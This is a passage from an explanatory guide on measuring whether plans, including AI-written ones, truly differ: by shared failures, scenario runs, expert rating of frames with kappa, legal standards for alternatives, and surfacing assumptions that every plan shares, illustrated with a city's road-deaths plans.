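A language model could extract a list of actions from each plan, but the list depends on how finely the model divides the actions. Suppose it lists plan A's actions as choosing sites, installing cameras and posting fines, and on a second try replaces "installing cameras" with "buying cameras" and "mounting cameras". The two lists share two actions out of five, so plan A has a distance of 0.6 from itself, which is more than twice the effect of the newsletter.

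A behaviour space is probably the most practical of these methods for a council. A person or a judge model has to answer only a few questions about each plan, and the council can see why two plans count as different. The quality of the result still depends on how well the features are chosen.

### Comparing consequences

A council may care less about how a plan works than about what it achieves and costs. Myers and Lee measured the distance between itineraries in this way. They scaled cost, travel time and distance covered so that each ran from 0 to 1, then treated the three values as coordinates:

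distance = √[(difference in cost)² + (difference in time)² + (difference in distance covered)²]

By this measure, the newsletter adds only its printing cost. But cameras and rebuilt junctions would count as the same plan if they cost the same and saved the same number of lives, unless the council added a criterion on which they differ, such as surveillance.

Consequences can also show which plans a user might choose. Nguyen and colleagues describe seven plans with different times and costs, for a user who wants to minimise a weighted sum of the two but hasn't stated the weights. Two of the plans are slower and more expensive than some other plan, so the user has no reason to choose them. Of the remaining five, only three are best for any weighting: a fast, expensive plan (time 4, cost 25), a slow, cheap one (time 12, cost 5) and one in between (time 7, cost 15). Nguyen and colleagues score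 a set by taking the weighted sum for its best plan under each weighting, then averaging over all weightings. Once a set includes those three plans, adding either of the other two doesn't improve its score.

That is reasonable if people add up weighted costs. But one of the two superfluous plans takes 10 units of time and costs 12, and it is the only one of the seven that meets limits of 10 on time and 12 on cost. A council with a deadline and a fixed budget may well have limits like these.

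### Which plans fail together?

A plan's consequences also depend on events the council can't control. One way to compare plans is to list some possible events, or scenarios, and record how each plan does in each. The table below uses the weaknesses already described for the road-deaths set.

| Plan | Court bars automated fines | Police lack officers | Building money runs out | Voters reject speed enforcement | Most victims die too soon for ambulances |
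|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Speed cameras | Fails | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
| B. "Smart enforcement corridors" | Fails | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
| C. Police patrols | Works | Fails | Works | Fails | Works |
| D. Rebuilt junctions | Works | Works | Fails | Works | Works |
| E. Faster ambulances | Works | Works | Works | Works | Fails |

The rows for A and B are identical, so B adds no protection. C takes the same approach as A and B but still works after the court ruling, so it adds some protection.

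The simplest distance between two rows is the share of scenarios in which the plans' results differ. It is 0.4 for A and C, and also for D and E. But D and E are the better pair for someone who wants a backup, because they never fail together, while A and C both fail if voters reject speed enforcement. Shared failures are therefore a more useful measure for choosing a backup.

Shared failures matter more when they are more probable. Suppose the probabilities are 20% for the court ruling, 30% for the police shortage and 5% for the voters' revolt, and that these events are independent. Plan C then fails 34% of the time overall but 45% of the time when A has failed, so it is a somewhat worse backup for A than its overall failure rate suggests. If the probability of a voters' revolt is 20% instead, C fails 69% of the time when A has failed. The table entries are the same in both cases.

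### Programs that failed together

Software engineers have studied shared failures for decades because of N-version programming. In this technique, several teams independently write a program to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If failures are independent, two of three programs will rarely fail on the same input.

The classic test of this assumption is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared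 the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. To find out whether they failed independently, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more programs would fail on the same input by chance:

expected shared failures = number of tests × (1 − P₀ − P₁)

P₀ is the probability that no program fails on a test, and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does. If failures are independent, both can be calculated from the programs' individual failure rates, and the probability that two or more programs fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the expected number of tests with two or more failures. The actual number was 1,255, and eight programs failed on two of those tests.

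Using programmers from two universities did not prevent shared mistakes, since every common fault in a preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both. The specification probably did not cause these mistakes, because Knight and Leveson had corrected it after an earlier experiment. Some of the mathematics was easy to get wrong. For instance, more than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others, which suggests that the shared faults were not just a result of using students instead of professionals.

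Programs that shared a fault did not always fail on the same inputs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight inputs. Two plans could similarly rest on the same mistaken belief but fail in different scenarios, so different rows in a table don't prove that the plans have different weaknesses.

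Programs written by AI show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, in 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many of the failures came from one mistake, which was to use the circle through three points when the specification calls for the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and in different programming languages.

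Majority voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, it cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the 387 comes from one bad program that failed 10,469 times, which any two better programs can outvote. But the worst groups still failed 419 times, so voting was much better at removing mistakes that only one program made than mistakes that several programs shared.

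*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems and 12 models, many of them small or fairly old. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the reliability gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and only 27% when all three came from the same model. Asking for unconventional solutions barely changed which tests the programs failed. This suggests that asking for more creative plans may not produce better backups. However, the result may not carry over to plans, because a program has one correct output for each input, while a city can reduce deaths in many ways.

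*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) compared pools of AI-written programs with older human-written ones and with mixed pairs. It found that the benefit of redundancy depended strongly on the specification, the programming language and how the programs were generated.

A council can't combine plans for cameras, junctions and ambulances by majority vote, but it can fund two of them at once or keep one in reserve. In both cases, the important measure is how often the two plans fail together.

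### Running plans through many futures

A table with five scenarios is easy to read but leaves out most of what could happen, including combinations of events. Robust decision making, a method associated with the RAND Corporation, replaces the short list with many runs of a computer model. Analysts collect the runs in a database and use statistics to find the features that distinguish futures in which a plan meets its goals from those in which it doesn't (Scientia, 2018). Decision makers can then revise the plan or look for one that does well across more futures.

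In 2012, RAND researchers helped the US Bureau of Reclamation use the method to study the next 50 years of the Colorado River Basin. According to RAND's *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, seven states took part in the study, which looked for water management strategies that would make the basin less vulnerable. Nobody could confidently predict how much water the river would carry or how much people would need. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) notes that the study evaluated whole portfolios of options against a possible gap between supply and demand.

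The same steps work on a small scale for road deaths. Take a city with 100 deaths a year that wants no more than 90. Suppose cameras cut deaths per kilometre driven by 20%, patrols by 15% and rebuilt junctions by 12%, and that cameras have no effect if a court bars the fines. Driving may grow by 0%, 10% or 20%. That gives six futures, with these numbers of deaths:

| Growth in driving | Automated fines | A. Cameras | C. Patrols | D. Junctions |
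|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Allowed | 80 | 85 | 88 |
| 0% | Barred | 100 | 85 | 88 |
| 10% | Allowed | 88 | 94 | 97 |
| 10% | Barred | 110 | 94 | 97 |
| 20% | Allowed | 96 | 102 | 106 |
| 20% | Barred | 120 | 102 | 106 |

Each plan meets the target in two of the six futures, so counting successes doesn't distinguish them. Cameras need a favourable court but still meet the target if driving grows somewhat, while patrols and junctions meet it only if driving doesn't grow. Patrols and junctions therefore succeed in the same two futures, although they work by different mechanisms. Patrols and cameras share a mechanism but succeed together in only one future. Cameras and patrols are therefore more distinct than patrols and junctions as a hedge against these two uncertainties.

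All three plans also miss the target if driving grows by 20%. The table shows this only because someone thought to vary the amount of driving. The earlier table of five scenarios didn't include that change, and in it each plan seemed to have a backup among the others.

### Predictions and blind spots

A council has to predict what its plans would do, whereas Knight and Leveson could run their programs. The council may know very little about, say, how drivers respond to patrols. In the model above, if patrols cut deaths per kilometre by 20% instead of 15%, they also meet the target when driving grows by 10%, so they no longer succeed in the same futures as junctions. Because a small change in one estimate can alter which plans look like duplicates, it is worth repeating the comparison with different estimates before dropping a plan.

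If the AI model that wrote a plan also predicts its outcomes, the same mistake can affect both. For example, if the model overestimates how much drivers fear fines, its table will make the camera plan look safer than it is. Using another company's model may not correct this, since models from different companies share some forecasting errors.

The choice of scenarios also affects the distances. If someone splits the court case into three rulings that all strike down automated fines, A and C differ in four scenarios out of seven, and their distance rises from 0.4 to 0.57 even though neither plan has changed. This is the same problem as in the newsletter example, except that the padding is in the list of scenarios instead of the list of actions. Weighting scenarios by probability avoids it, provided that the three rulings together get the same probability as the original court scenario.

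Missing scenarios are harder to deal with. A planner that assumes traffic will stay at its present level will probably assume the same when it lists what could go wrong. It helps to get scenarios from people who haven't seen the plans, or to create them by negating the plans' assumptions one at a time. Even the million tests in the 1986 experiment had a gap of this kind. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that no test would have revealed a fault shared by all 27 programs and the reference program.

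## Expert judgment of how plans frame the problem

A council's five plans may work by different mechanisms and fail in different futures, yet all share one view of why people are dying on its roads. Plans often leave this view unstated, so a program can't simply calculate whether they share it, and someone has to read them and judge. Readers can easily disagree about how a plan frames the problem, so they need a clear definition of a frame and a careful procedure.

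### The four parts of a frame

A widely used definition of framing comes from research on news and political communication. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more noticeable. A frame can include a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral evaluation and a remedy. During the Cold War, for example, American news coverage presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, communist rebels as the cause, their conduct as atheistic aggression, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

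The table applies the four parts to the plans for reducing road deaths. Its last row is a frame that the set lacks.

| Plans | Problem | Cause | Evaluation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Cars hit people at deadly speeds | Drivers go too fast | Speeding drivers are to blame | Catch and fine them |
| D | Road users collide at junctions | The layout puts them in each other's way | A small mistake shouldn't cost a life | Rebuild the junctions |
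| E | Injured people die who could have lived | Help arrives too late | The city owes the injured prompt care | Send ambulances faster |
| None | Residents face the risk of a crash on every errand | People must drive too much | The city has left them no alternative | Run more buses and allow homes near jobs |

If the problem is that drivers go too fast, the city can slow cars down without changing anyone's trips. If the problem is that people have to drive too much, even careful commuters are part of it, and the remedy is to make their trips shorter or unnecessary. A council that accepted the first explanation would probably consider a bus timetable irrelevant to road safety.

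Entman notes that a text need not contain all four parts. A plan nearly always states its remedy, but a reader may have to infer the rest. The evaluation is especially easy to miss, but it can affect who pays. For example, blaming speeding drivers makes fines seem fair, while blaming the layout suggests the city should pay.

Frames and approaches can vary separately. Two plans might both propose cameras, one as a punishment for reckless drivers and the other as a stopgap on roads so wide that they invite speeding. These plans have the same approach but different frames. American news coverage before the war with Iraq over Kuwait had different approaches within the same frame. Entman describes it as offering two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war likely later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was not among them. Politicians argued over which remedy was better, and the coverage included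 different facts and evaluations for each. But it was uniform about the problem, its cause and who was in the wrong, so someone who counted only remedies would have found a real debate and missed the shared frame.

Entman also uses "framing" for something that would count here as surface diversity. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that one programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble, but only 22% did when told that 400 people would die under the same programme. A camera plan that "saves 20 lives" and one that "leaves 80 deaths" may appeal to different council members, but if the city has 100 deaths a year, the two predictions are the same. Raters should see both plans' outcomes stated in the same terms.

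### How to rate frames

The raters should know the subject but should not have written the plans. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) did not follow this rule in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, where people and language models wrote new options for moral dilemmas. To rate the options' quality, they picked skilled writers from the pool that had written the human ones. These raters understood the definitions well, but people who have spent hours writing such options may favour the kind they would write themselves. The models' options still scored higher, so bias towards the human writers can't explain the result.

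Having raters from several professions also helps. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulations and used a language model to label commenters' main concerns. Economic concerns made up 63% of industry's concerns, and legal concerns made up 67% of law firms' concerns. Among labour unions, safety was the most common concern, at 39%. The groups differed even when they commented on the same regulation. A panel of only traffic engineers might therefore agree about the plans' frames mainly because its members see road deaths the same way.

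Before the rating starts, an editor should put the plans into a common format, with similar lengths and the same units, and remove any sign of who or what wrote them. Entman points out that keywords and stock phrases can carry a frame, so even small edits can change it. Replacing "high-speed roads" with "speeding drivers", for example, shifts the cause from the roads to the drivers. A second person should check that each edited plan keeps the original's problem, cause, evaluation and remedy.

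Hiding the author's name may not be enough. Choi and colleagues gave people and 15 language models two original options and two new ones for each dilemma. On average, the models chose one of the new options 41% of the time when a person had written them and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. People did so 60% and 62% of the time. GPT-5 and the human writers worked on different dilemmas, so the gap may have other causes. The models' prompt didn't say who wrote the options, so if the models did prefer GPT-5's, they must have been responding to the text itself. This is another reason to standardise the wording, particularly if a judge model will help with the rating.

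Raters can sort the whole set into groups or answer a question about each pair. Sorting is faster, and with 50 plans it avoids 1,225 questions. As with approaches, pairwise questions are better for a small set because they can reveal a plan that combines two frames. Asking about the problem, cause, evaluation and remedy separately takes longer but shows where two plans differ. The two camera plans described above, for example, would match on remedy and differ on cause.

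The raters also need a written definition of what counts as the same frame. Two plans could be said to share a frame if a person who accepted either plan's account of the problem and its cause would see the other plan as a direct response to that problem. Someone who thinks drivers go too fast would see patrols as a direct response, but not buses. Rebuilt junctions are harder to classify because a tighter junction also slows cars down. The definition should therefore include examples of how to decide such cases.

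In a 30-minute training, Choi and colleagues showed their writers worked examples and common mistakes, such as adding a procedural condition to an existing option and calling the result a new frame. Their raters used a checklist to judge whether an option changed the structure of the dilemma, for instance by treating a conflict between individuals as an institutional problem, or by bringing in new people, a different time horizon or a different decision-maker. Much of this would work for plans too. For example, moving responsibility for road deaths from the driver to the city's planning office changes both the decision-maker and the time horizon.

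Each rater should work alone, and the results should show how far the raters agreed. In the study by Choi and colleagues, two raters scored each checklist item as yes (1), a bit (0.5) or no (0), and the main results are averages. An average of 0.5 can mean that both raters answered "a bit", or that one answered "yes" and the other "no". In the second case the raters disagreed, which matters to a council trying to find out whether two plans share a frame.

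### Measuring agreement with kappa

The share of answers on which two raters agree can be misleading, because they would agree on some by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict.

One rater might sort the road-deaths plans by where the problem lies, putting A, B and C under drivers, D under road layout and E under medical care. Another might sort them by whether the problem is the crash or what happens afterwards, putting A, B, C and D under the crash and E under what happens afterwards. We can compare the two sortings by marking each of the ten pairs of plans as "same" or "different" for each rater. The first rater has three "same" pairs and the second has six.

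Both raters call the three enforcement pairs the same and the four pairs that include E different, so they agree on seven of the ten pairs, an observed agreement of 0.70. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater gave the same number of "same" answers but distributed them at random. Both would answer "same" with probability 0.3 × 0.6 and "different" with probability 0.7 × 0.4, for a total of 0.46. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.46) ÷ (1 − 0.46), or 0.44.

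All three mismatches come from a single disagreement about whether the junction plan belongs with enforcement. Ten pairs from five plans therefore provide much less evidence than ten unrelated pairs. Testing whether people can apply a definition of frames reliably would require many more plans, preferably from several decisions.

Kappa also makes it easier to compare tests with different numbers of possible answers. The annotators who compared mathematical solutions for Lee and colleagues chose between two answers and agreed on 80% of pairs. If each answered "same" about half the time, their kappa was about 0.6. In a check by Spangher and colleagues, a person labelled 52 pairs of claims without seeing a judge model's labels. The person and the model agreed on 86.5% of pairs, not much more than 80%, but their kappa was 0.80. There were more than two possible labels, and the reported figures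 imply that chance agreement was only about a third.

Researchers often call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial", following a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, but the scale's cut-offs are arbitrary. Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most pairs, if they give nearly all the pairs the same answer. Suppose two raters compare 20 pairs of plans. Both answer "same" for 16 pairs, and they disagree on the other four, with each rater answering "different" for two of them. They agree on 80% of pairs, but chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, so kappa is −0.11.

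This could easily happen with AI-written plans if most of them share a frame. The test should therefore include some pairs that clearly differ, and the results should include how many times raters gave each answer as well as kappa. With more than two raters, one can calculate kappa for each pair of raters and report the average and range.

### When raters continue to disagree

A low kappa in the first round often means the definition is vague. The raters should then revise it and test it on new pairs, as with definitions of approach.

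If the experts still disagree, the pattern of disagreement matters more than the average. When most of it is about one plan, that plan may be ambiguous. Plan D might rebuild junctions to keep road users apart or to force drivers to slow down, and the second purpose would frame the problem much as the camera plan does. The council can ask for a version that states which cause it is meant to address. This is useful regardless of the experts' disagreement, because the two versions might need different building work.

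Raters can also disagree because of their backgrounds. Traffic engineers might put A to D in one group because all four make crashes less frequent or less severe, while public health researchers might separate punishing drivers from changing their surroundings. Both groups may understand the plans equally well but disagree about which differences matter. An accurate report would give both counts, for example "two frames according to the engineers and three according to the health researchers", because an average of two and a half would match neither group's view.

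Adding raters won't settle some disagreements about the evaluation. For example, whether it is fair to blame a driver for speeding on a road that seems built for speed is partly a moral question, and council members may want to answer it themselves. The raters can at least show the council members that the plans take different positions on it.

Sometimes the answers show no pattern and kappa stays near 0 even though the test includes a good mix of pairs. In that case, there is little support for claiming that the set contains three frames or only one. The council should read the plans without relying on either count.

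### Environmental law and military planning

Some institutions already have to judge whether alternatives differ enough. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects and to compare alternatives. Opponents of a project can challenge the agency's alternatives in court if they are too similar.

An early example is *Muckleshoot Indian Tribe v. U.S. Forest Service* (1999), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Forest Service wanted to exchange land near Huckleberry Mountain, in Washington state, with the timber company Weyerhaeuser. It developed six versions of the exchange, but its final environmental statement considered only two of them and the option of doing nothing. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's case summary, *Muckleshoot Indian Tribe v. US Forest Serv*,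 the court ruled that this range was inadequate because the two exchanges were virtually identical.

The Ninth Circuit's *Friends of Yosemite v. Kempthorne* (2008) examines in more detail what makes alternatives different. The National Park Service had to limit the harm that visitors do to the Merced River in Yosemite. Besides an option with no new action, it offered three alternatives. All three relied mainly on the same programme, in which staff would monitor the condition of the river area and respond when it fell below set standards. One added a limit of 5.32 million visitors a year, above the record of 4.19 million, and another added a limit of 3.27 million.

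The judges found these alternatives "virtually indistinguishable" and "not varied enough to allow for a real, informed choice" because all three used the same primary mechanism and their limits for the first five years were essentially identical. The Park Service's own lawyer had advised it to analyse other ways of limiting visitors as well. The court gave more weight to the shared mechanism than to the difference between limits of 5.32 million and 3.27 million visitors, much as Lee and colleagues' judge ignored superficial differences between solutions. Arguably, those two limits would have had very different consequences, since the lower one would have turned people away in a year like the record one.

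Both rulings were about what this reference calls approach. Neither addressed whether the agency had defined the problem too narrowly, although that can determine how many alternatives a court expects. The law firm Perkins Coie's article *Ninth Circuit Upholds Analysis of Narrow Range of Alternatives in EIS* (2012) describes a case about thinning an experimental forest in Oregon. The court first rejected the claim that the Forest Service had stated the project's purpose too narrowly. It then accepted an environmental impact statement with only two alternatives, which were virtually identical.

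The prompt for a plan set works rather like this statement of purpose. Cameras and patrols may be a reasonable range if the council asks for ways to catch speeding drivers, but they are not if it asks for ways to reduce road deaths. An evaluator who compares only the plans could miss that the prompt's writer had already chosen the frame.

The law has changed since these rulings. Congress amended the act in 2023 to require a reasonable range of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the proposal's purpose and need. In 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations under the act, and the Supreme Court held in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County that judges should defer substantially to agencies' choices about what their environmental studies cover. Agencies must still consider alternatives, but a court today might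 well accept a range that the Ninth Circuit rejected.

US Army doctrine has a similar test for courses of action, the alternative plans that staff officers prepare for a commander. Each must be feasible, acceptable, suitable, distinguishable and complete. To be distinguishable, a plan must differ significantly from the others, for instance in how the troops manoeuvre, the order of events or the use of the reserve. Renaming a plan would not be enough. But a plan must also accomplish the mission to be suitable, so the officers can produce five clearly distinguishable plans without anyone questioning how the mission defines the problem.

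### How a model responds to proposed regulations

There is some evidence that language models tend to accept a proposal's framing of the problem. Spangher and colleagues built a test called DOCKETBench from 558 proposed US regulations and the public comments on them. They asked language models how each rule should change, then compared the points that models and people made. The table shows what GPT-5 mini, a small and now outdated model, recommended and how it argued.

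| Share of claims | GPT-5 mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend modifying the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Oppose it | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Support it | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| Argue about procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argue from values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argue from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

A person who recommends a modification usually accepts the agency's account of the problem. If a city proposed speed cameras, a typical modification might be publishing their locations a month in advance. An opponent could argue that the city shouldn't fine people for how they drive when it has given them no other way to get to work, which changes both the cause and the evaluation of the problem. However, whether someone opposes or modifies a proposal is only loosely connected to how they frame the problem. Someone can oppose a camera rule just because the fines are too low, and a modification that adds bus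 services could bring in a new frame.

The comparison also favours modification, so the gap between 5.1% and 30.4% may overstate how reluctant the model is to oppose a proposal. Asking how a rule should change invites suggestions for modifying it, and people who object to a rule have more reason to comment than people who don't mind it. The differences in argument are harder to explain this way, because a request for changes doesn't prevent anyone from arguing from values.

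The same study also compared "argumentative frames", which are kinds of argument, such as an appeal to what a law was meant to achieve. Spangher and colleagues found that 79% of GPT-5 mini's frames matched one that a person had used about the same rule, and 56% of people's matched one of the model's. A model and a person can make the same kind of argument while disagreeing about what the problem is, so a high match rate is compatible with a narrow range of frames in Entman's sense, even though it seems to suggest a wider one.

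Spangher and colleagues also told models to write as members of particular groups, such as labour unions or industry. This changed which side the models took much more than which real arguments they made. If the same is true of plans, asking for one plan from a driver's point of view and one from a bus passenger's may produce plans that differ in their attitude to speed cameras but not in their explanation of road deaths.

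### Compromises and reframed alternatives

Choi and colleagues tested whether models can leave a given frame when explicitly asked to. Each of their 307 dilemmas began with two options. A compromise had to preserve at least one important aim of each option through a concrete trade-off. A reframed alternative had to change the conflict by introducing a new moral principle, a person or group the dilemma left out, or a different time scale or institutional setting.

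Suppose a council has to choose between speed cameras on every main road, for safety, and no cameras, for privacy. A compromise would be to install cameras only on the most dangerous roads and delete the photographs after a week, but the council would still be deciding how much surveillance to accept in exchange for safety. A reframed alternative would be to treat speeding as a problem of road design and narrow the roads so that drivers slow down without being watched.

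People preferred compromises, choosing them in 35% of dilemmas when a person had written the new options and 38% when GPT-5 had. They chose reframed alternatives in 26% and 24% of dilemmas, close to the 25% expected from picking one of the four options at random. The models also preferred compromises on average. In the few human-facing dilemmas about safety and security, people and models rarely chose either kind of new option. Choi and colleagues suggest that people want a more decisive answer when someone's safety is at stake. If this applies to road deaths, a council might pass over a plan that reframes the problem even when its planners have included one.

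The prompt affected these choices too. The standard prompt told models to consider ethics, feasibility and whether an option helped resolve the conflict. With a neutral prompt, all 12 models in a follow-up test chose the two kinds of new option less often.

The models outscored the human writers at reframing the dilemmas. Two raters scored how far each alternative changed the structure of the conflict, on a scale from 0 to 100. The human alternatives averaged 60, compared with 77.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 84 for Qwen 3.5 and 90 for GPT-5. The human writers were graduate students or graduates who aimed to finish at least 15 dilemmas in a session of about two hours, so they had roughly eight minutes per dilemma to write two new options. Experts with more time might have done better.

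The different requests may explain why these results seem to conflict with DOCKETBench. Spangher and colleagues asked how a rule should change, while Choi and colleagues defined reframing and told the models to do it. Models may be able to change a frame but seldom do so unless asked, although the two studies also used different tasks and mostly different models. A council could test this with little extra work by asking for one more plan that defines the problem differently from all the others, and having the raters compare its frame with the rest.

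The evaluation should ask about feasibility separately from reframing. When a larger group of online raters compared reframed alternatives two at a time, GPT-5's won 69% of comparisons on how well they reframed the conflict but only 44% on feasibility. Claude Sonnet 4.5's won 51% on reframing and 59% on feasibility. Nobody carried out any of the alternatives, so the feasibility scores are raters' opinions of a sentence or two of text.

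## Finding assumptions that every plan shares

Experts might find three frames in the road-deaths set, yet all five plans work only if the amount of driving stays about the same. Comparing the plans more carefully would not reveal this assumption, because they all share it.

Suppose the junction plan (D) and the ambulance plan (E) each need three things to be true, with none in common. The formula for comparing action sets, applied to these lists, gives a distance of 1. If someone adds "driving stays about the same" to both lists, six of the seven distinct items still differ, so the distance falls only to 6/7, or about 0.86. The shared assumption makes the plans look only slightly more alike, as a shared mention of the city's name would. More often, nobody writes the assumption down, so it has no effect on a measure based on the text.

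To find a shared assumption, someone has to compare each plan with what could happen in the world, instead of with the other plans.

### A table of assumptions

A council could do this in six steps:

1. For each plan separately, list what has to be true for the plan to reach its goal.
2. Merge items that amount to the same assumption.
3. Make a table with a row for each assumption and a column for each plan. For every cell, ask whether the plan needs the assumption, even if that plan's own list left it out.
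4. Mark the rows that every plan fills.
5. Note whether the request fixed each of these assumptions or the planner added it.
6. Suppose that each added assumption is false, and work out which plans still reach the goal.

For the road-deaths set, the table might look like this:

| What has to be true | A | B | C | D | E | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success means fewer deaths | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Request |
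| The amount of driving stays about the same | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Planner |
| Crash records show where people die | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Planner |
| Drivers slow down if they expect a penalty | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | Planner |
| Courts allow automated fines | ✓ | ✓ | | | | Planner |
| The police can spare officers | | | ✓ | | | Planner |
| The building money lasts | | | | ✓ | | Planner |
| Most victims live until an ambulance could reach them | | | | | ✓ | Planner |

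The result depends a lot on which assumptions are merged. The list for the camera plan might include "traffic doesn't grow", the list for the junction plan "junctions carry no more cars than now", and the list for the ambulance plan "the number of emergency calls stays the same". Taken literally, these are three different assumptions, each made by one plan, so no row is full. It helps to ask whether a single event could make all three false. A 20% rise in driving would, so they belong in one row. Merging too freely can make plans seem to share an assumption when they don't. "The money lasts" could cover both the building budget and the patrols' wages, but one budget could run out without the other.

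The last column shows who made each assumption. The council asked for plans to cut road deaths and didn't mention traffic, so the planner added the assumption about driving. If the council had asked for plans that don't restrict driving, its request would have ruled out a reduction in driving, but the planner would still have added the assumption that driving doesn't grow.

### Supposing that an assumption is false

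The earlier model of the city had 100 road deaths a year and a target of no more than 90. In that model, the camera, patrol and junction plans all missed the target if driving grew by 20%. Suppose that faster ambulances, which the model left out, prevent 11% of deaths.

| Plan | Deaths if driving stays the same | Deaths if driving grows by 20% | Growth the plan can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B. Cameras | 80 | 96 | 12.5% |
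| C. Patrols | 85 | 102 | 5.9% |
| D. Junctions | 88 | 106 | 2.3% |
| E. Ambulances | 89 | 107 | 1.1% |

The ambulance plan also misses the target if driving grows that much. The last column is arguably more useful, because nobody expects driving to stay exactly the same. The plans share the assumption, but some depend on it more than others, which the ticks in the first table don't show.

The council has to decide what counts as failure before it starts. With no plan, 20% more driving would mean 120 deaths, so the cameras would still save 24 lives, four more than if driving had stayed the same. The council can therefore ignore the growth in traffic if it only wants to know whether cameras are better than nothing, but not if it has promised to cut deaths to 90.

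An assumption can also be false in the other direction. If driving fell by 10%, the city would reach its target without any of the five plans, which strongly suggests that the set is missing a plan to reduce driving.

A full row doesn't always mean that every plan would fail if the assumption were false. Suppose the crash records are misleading because they leave out people who die later in hospital. The council may then have chosen the wrong locations under every plan, but it could move cameras, patrols and ambulances. Only plan D would fail, because the council can't move a rebuilt junction.

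### Older planning methods

Management researchers were working on hidden assumptions long before AI systems wrote plans. *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (Mason, 1969) says that a good planning technique must expose the assumptions behind a plan so that managers can reconsider them, and must also suggest better assumptions. Richard Mason, Ian Mitroff and Jim Emshoff later developed a procedure called strategic assumption surfacing and testing.

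The University of Cambridge's *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing* describes a method in which a company forms groups of six to eight people who get on well. The groups should differ from one another as much as possible in knowledge and outlook, and each might start from a different policy option. Each group lists its assumptions, perhaps by thinking about everyone with a stake in the issue. It then drops any assumption if it wouldn't matter that the opposite were true, and rates the rest for importance and certainty. Finally, the groups meet to debate their lists.

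This procedure is better at finding assumptions the groups disagree on than assumptions they share. When the groups meet, they treat the assumptions everyone accepts as premises and go on to debate the contentious ones. Assumptions that a group rates as both important and certain become the "bedrock" of the policy. If every group feels sure that traffic will stay at its present level, that belief could become part of the bedrock of the city's policy. It is therefore safer to negate every full row of the table, including the rows nobody doubts.

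Assumption-based planning, which the RAND Corporation developed for the US Army's long-range planning, avoids this problem in principle. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as any assertion about the future that underlies a plan, however sure people are that it is true. An assumption is important if negating it would significantly change the plan, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. That period matters for the city because driving is unlikely to grow by 12.5% in one year but might well do so in fifteen.

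Planners then prepare for the vulnerable assumptions in three ways:

- Signposts are events that show an assumption becoming more or less likely to fail. The city could watch for a traffic count 5% above today's.
- Shaping actions protect an assumption or make it fail. The city could limit new parking to discourage extra driving.
- Hedging actions prepare for the failure. The city could install cameras now and have designs for the junctions ready. If the two effects multiply, cameras and junctions together would keep deaths to 84 even with 20% more driving.

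RAND's researchers applied the method to an Army concept for future combat. They read the documents, interviewed the concept's developers, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions. The documents stated 15 of these, and the other eight were implicit. Dewar and colleagues looked back at a sample of the list and judged that only the implicit assumptions in it were arguably important. A council that reads only a plan's "Assumptions" section might therefore miss the most important ones.

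To find implicit assumptions, Dewar and colleagues suggest looking at the choices in a plan. An army that decides to stress offensive operations probably assumes something about the world. A promise to train the best soldiers is less informative, because no army would plan to train the worst. The next step is to look for evidence that the plan relies on the assumption, such as the lack of any discussion of what to do if it is false. If a camera plan bases 15 years of savings on this year's traffic, with no forecast and no fallback, it depends on stable traffic whether or not the text mentions it.

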